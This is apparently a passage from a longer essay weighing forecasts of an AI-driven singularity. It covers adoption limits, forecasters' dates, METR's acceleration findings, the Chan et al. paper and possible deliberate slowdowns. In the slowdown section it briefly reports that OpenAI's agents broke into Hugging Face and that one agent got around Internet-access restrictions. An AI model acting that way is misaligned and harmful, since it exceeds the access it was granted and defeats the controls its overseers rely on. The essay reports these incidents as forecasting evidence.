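By the time a worker finishes a two-year course started today, the AI systems it prepared them for will be eight training runs out of date. New workers with newer skills won't quickly replace current ones either, since three-quarters of today's workers will still be in the labour force in ten years. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect faster change to do more harm. They compare it with the sudden growth of Chinese imports, which some economists think hurt workers more because it happened so fast.

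Jobs have mostly adapted so far. Jones recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their work, and automating it made the rest more valuable. But if AI could do all of a job's tasks, wages in that job would fall. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that economists disagree about whether AI is already reducing employment. David Autor expects effects within five to ten years and thinks institutions are unprepared.

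Governments and voters can slow change further, as local opposition to data centres already has in the United States. Better software doesn't automatically speed up courts, regulators or parliaments.

### Going around the slow adopters

A defender of rapid change can reply that it doesn't depend on existing firms adopting AI. New firms could start with AI managers and robot workers, and take customers from firms that were still retraining their staff. If these new firms began with 0.1 per cent of the economy and doubled their share every year, they would have half of it in nine years, or in eighteen if their share doubled every two years.

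Competition between countries would add to the pressure. If one country let its robot factories grow by 25 per cent a year, their output would be about nine times as large after ten years, and rival countries might find it hard to keep their own restrictions. Slow adopters would then delay the transformation only until another country went ahead.

This is the best reply to the argument from adoption. AI-run firms wouldn't have to retrain people, but they would still need land, electricity, permits and customers, and they would still have to wait for drug trials and for power stations that take years to build. They would also need robots good enough to do most physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, and most of them do one repetitive job inside a factory.

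Getting from there to over a billion capable robots would take eight doublings. That would take eight years if robots and their factories could double in number every year, or thirty-two if each doubling took four years, as building a chip factory does today. At the faster pace, robots could transform the physical economy within about a decade of suitable ones becoming available. At the slower pace, this would take until at least the late 2050s, even if suitable robots were available now.

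## When do forecasters expect it, and what do their dates assume?

Most published dates are for events that would come before a technological singularity, such as AI that can do AI research unaided or match people at all office work. Hardly anyone gives a date for when a century's worth of general progress would happen within ten years. A forecast of 2027 and one of 2050 may therefore be about different events. Some forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down.

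### How the old predictions turned out

In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century". His date was too early by at least a quarter of a century, but one miss doesn't show that he reasoned badly, since he gave only a probability.

Vinge predicted that the "technological means to create superhuman intelligence" would exist by 2023, and it is unclear whether that came true. He expected superhuman intelligence itself to arrive between 2005 and 2030, a window that has four years left.

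Kurzweil gave separate dates for human-level AI and for the singularity. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, with judges interviewing each candidate for two hours. Computers can already pass shorter versions. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program, and they picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil may well win his bet, although a machine that can pass for a person can't necessarily do research.

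In 2005, he set the date of the singularity itself as 2045. By then, he wrote, the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Nobody can check that prediction yet. He put the singularity sixteen years after human-level AI, whereas some current forecasters expect AI to go from automating its own research to outperforming people at nearly everything in a year or two.

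In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions did not differ noticeably from non-experts'. If people say "in about twenty years" in every decade, their answers contain little information about AI. The most prominent recent forecasts instead give very near dates, which can move by years within a few months.

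### What forecasters say now

The earliest detailed dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

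Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, has given probabilities that an AI system will build its successor without human involvement. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this an "internal goal" and said the company might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

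Larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus combines predictions from anyone who joins its website. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Condition or limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
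| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company prefers AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI | 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| The same group | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | part of the same forecast |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | AI builds its successor without people | about 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | one person's judgement |
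| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | a company target |
| Metaculus, July 2026 (about 1,800 people) | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | depends on a fixed list of tests |
| Metaculus, July 2026 (about 1,900 people) | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | the tests include assembling a model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | assumes it happens before 2100 |
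| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 | science continues undisturbed |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 | science continues undisturbed |

The Forecasting Research Institute's dates make the event look closer than its panel expected, because they apply only if the event happens before 2100. The typical panellist gave that an 80 per cent chance. Half of that probability falls by 2050, so the panel's overall chance of seeing the event by then is roughly 40 per cent.

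In a small 2025 pilot, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the feedback loop more directly, by asking how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The typical expert said about 20 per cent and the typical superforecaster about 8 per cent. Those answers now look low, because a year later METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range that included three times as fast.

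For the other study, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would progress from assisting researchers to developing AI by itself, but disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

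### A warning from 22 researchers

In September 2026, 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of deep learning, along with Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The researchers conclude that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They think an intelligence explosion could follow, but they do not predict one. In their view, AI does not yet contribute enough to research to trigger one, though newer systems are probably approaching that threshold.

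The only near-term date in the paper is mid-2028. "Some tentative extrapolations" suggest that by then AI will complete research projects that take people months. They extrapolate from METR's time horizon, assuming it keeps doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024.

The paper also estimates how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by that figure gives 20 million researchers, which the authors say could be too high or too low by a factor of ten. They assume that an expert AI researcher would need no more computing power than today's models. If it had to think a hundred times as long about each problem, the estimate would fall to 200,000, still far more than the number of people any AI company employs.

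They then calculate how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. Averaging estimates for three fields of AI research gives a λ (how well researchers work in parallel) of 1.40 and a β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

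This result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if some of them duplicate one another's work. If λ were 0.5 and the returns to research, r, stayed at about 1.4, the tenfold speed-up would take about 44 months. In two of the three fields, the 90 per cent range for r also includes values below 1, at which progress would never speed up. The tenfold speed-up could also take less time than calculated, because millions of new AI researchers might make the first doubling much shorter than 4.5 months.

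Chan and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and leave shortages of computing power and data out of the calculation. Their paper makes a good case for preparing for an intelligence explosion, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular date.

### Which event does the date belong to?

By the loosest definition, the singularity has already begun. Several leaders of AI companies said so in August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), which defines it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. METR's findings suggest that this has happened at Anthropic, but a doubling in the pace of AI research is far short of a century of general progress in ten years.

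Forecasters give later dates for stricter definitions, even when they worry that an intelligence explosion is imminent. In June 2026, Hinton told Fortune (2026) that AI would close the gap with Albert Einstein "maybe not in the next few years" but within about twenty years. That forecast is compatible with expecting AI research to be automated sooner, since most of that research doesn't require Einstein's ability.

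Forecasts can also change with the wording of the question, even when the event is essentially the same. In the AI Impacts survey, some participants estimated when machines could do every task, and others estimated when machines could do every occupation. A machine that could do every task better than people could presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps the participants asked about occupations thought of surgeons and plumbers. With a gap this large, neither date deserves much confidence.

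Forecasters also disagree when they define the milestone in similar ways. Lifland's group gives roughly even odds of AI that automates all white-collar work before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about something close to this, and their median was 2050. The experts answered about six months earlier, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, but that alone can hardly explain a gap of more than twenty years. The two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving and how hard the remaining work is.

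According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The definition requires abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

This no longer sounds absurd in mathematics. thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems, in a form that a computer can check. But in most other disciplines a program can't verify each step, and in the autumn AI was still mainly an assistant in Anthropic's own research. Unless the company has a far better system that it hasn't released, it will probably miss its date on a strict reading of "most disciplines".

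### Starting points and trends

A forecaster who extrapolates a trend has to choose a starting point, a growth rate and the level the trend must reach. Tadepalli notes that researchers have no agreed measure of how far AI has automated research, so forecasters make these choices differently.

The next table shows how much the choices matter. It starts from METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. It shows when each figure would reach 500 hours, or about three months of full-time human work.

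| Doubling time | Starting from the 50% figure | Starting from the 80% figure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | July 2027 | June 2028 |
| 4.5 months | mid-2028 | September 2029 |
| 7 months | October 2029 | October 2031 |

All six dates come from the same model and the same tests. Each doubling time is defensible, since seven months describes the whole period from 2019 to 2025 and the shorter ones describe recent years.

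The AI Futures Project has repeatedly changed its dates for similar reasons. When it published its best-known scenario, AI 2027, in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case. In December 2025 the group replaced its model, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI in the years before full automation.

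Three months later the dates moved closer again. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group had adopted METR's newer set of tasks, shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4 to 4.5 months, and cut the time horizon it thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The last change removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly seven months, from the forecast without any change in what AI can do.

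Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described "huge weaknesses" in this method in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon should grow faster than exponentially, which can change the predicted date enormously. The group therefore began using two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their engineers.

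Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Then METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and within a week the whole group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They calculated that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the original AI 2027 scenario.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, drew an even more dramatic conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. If AI progress continues at twice its old pace, the next three years will bring six years of progress, or about twenty if the pace also doubles every year. METR has observed one doubling, which is consistent with both scenarios.

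Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from two other companies, OpenAI and Google, show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

This is a strong objection to extrapolating from tidy benchmark tasks, and it applies directly to the dates in the table. It is weaker against METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released enough detail. Anthropic may be moving faster than OpenAI, or its benchmark scores may overstate its progress in real work, and there isn't enough public evidence to tell which.

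A forecast date also depends on the supply of chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found that slower growth in computing power could delay by seven years the arrival of AI that completes month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time.

### What if people slow it down?

Lifland's group assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science would continue undisturbed. These assumptions are useful for studying the technology, but a prediction of what will happen also has to account for the chance that governments or companies intervene.

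In 2026, companies showed that they would stop work over specific safety problems. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and in August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on Internet access. It also shelved a model planned for release in October.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked all the leading laboratories to slow down together. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

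So far the effect seems small. By late November, thezvi reported that OpenAI had released new versions of its leading models. The company had also proposed measuring the pace of development by perplexity, which tracks how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. An agreed measure would make a joint slowdown easier to enforce, but companies still have to agree to slow down. The pauses so far have lasted weeks or perhaps months. Delays that short matter for a forecast of 2027 but hardly affect one that covers thirty years.

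A slowdown agreed between governments could have a much larger effect. In AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

Governments could also limit the pace of AI progress instead of stopping research. Chan and colleagues suggest considering limits on how much capabilities can increase within a given period. If a rule held AI progress to twice its old pace, and everyone obeyed it, the next thirty years would bring at most sixty years of progress at the old pace, however high the returns to research. Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because one company or country could gain a lot by secretly breaking it.

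### Multiplying the steps

One way to combine these uncertainties is to break a singularity into steps and multiply their probabilities. The table does this with three sets of invented figures, each one a reasonable person might choose. Each probability after the first assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Cautious | Middle | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research by 2046 | 60% | 80% | 95% |
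| Progress then accelerates for long enough to leave human ability far behind | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Technology in general could then reach ten times today's pace by 2056 | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| No deliberate slowdown delays this past 2056 | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| **All four** | **2%** | **12%** | **48%** |

The confident total is 22 times the cautious one, although the two columns never differ by more than a factor of 3.5 on any single step. People who disagree moderately about each step can therefore find each other's conclusions ridiculous.

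Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. People often estimate each step separately, which can make the product far too low. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, AI research is easy to automate and speed up, and each of the four steps has a 90 per cent chance. In the other it is hard, and each step has a 30 per cent chance.

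The chance that all four steps succeed is 66 per cent in the easy world and about 1 per cent in the hard one, for an average of 33 per cent. Each step has a 60 per cent chance when averaged over both worlds, and multiplying four of those gives only 13 per cent. That figure is too low because each success is evidence that we live in the easy world. After the first step succeeds, the chance of the next one rises from 60 to 75 per cent, and after three successes the chance of the fourth is 88 per cent.

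Some steps could make others less likely. A sudden acceleration would make a deliberate slowdown more likely, as the reaction to METR's assessment suggests. Lifland's group called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Multiplying separate estimates would ignore this dependence and make the combined probability too high. A chain of steps also covers only one route, so it leaves out cases such as a slow start in software followed by faster growth through chips and robots.

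### Can we trust the forecasters?

Kokotajlo has a better record than most. In 2021 he wrote a scenario of the following five years, and Astral Codex Ten credits it with getting most of the story right. Its clearest mistakes were dates that were too late. It predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. His later record is weaker. According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, he had given only about a 4 per cent chance to acceleration as fast as METR reported.

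Others were surprised as well. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, as thezvi notes. More cautious forecasters have also had to correct themselves. AI Impacts' forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between its 2022 and 2023 surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

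These errors are mostly in the same direction, which is a reason to expect AI to improve faster than the typical survey answer implies. They don't justify adopting the earliest date, because benchmarks have improved much faster than economic output. Forecasters can also overreact to one new report. thezvi, who is very worried about rapid progress, thinks some people are now overreacting and puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

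The recent forecasts are also less independent than they look, because Lifland's group and Cotra both relied heavily on the same METR assessment. Treating their forecasts as separate confirmations partly counts METR's evidence twice. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Several of these people know one another well. Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board and sees a "reasonable chance" that AI will cause a disaster with very many deaths within six months. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even people in AI safety mostly think such extreme risks are a few years away. Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it depends on the company for access.

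Both sides have financial incentives. An AI company that is raising money benefits if investors expect its products to transform the economy soon, and a group that warns of disaster attracts more attention and donations when the disaster seems close. A company that sells chips or wants to avoid regulation has reason to say that fears of an intelligence explosion are exaggerated, and an academic who has spent years calling AI overrated has a reputation to protect. Since nearly everyone with detailed knowledge has an interest like these, it is more useful to ask forecasters to state in advance what would change their minds than to judge them by their motives. Lifland's group has made that fairly easy, because its main prediction will come true or fail by the end of 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown.
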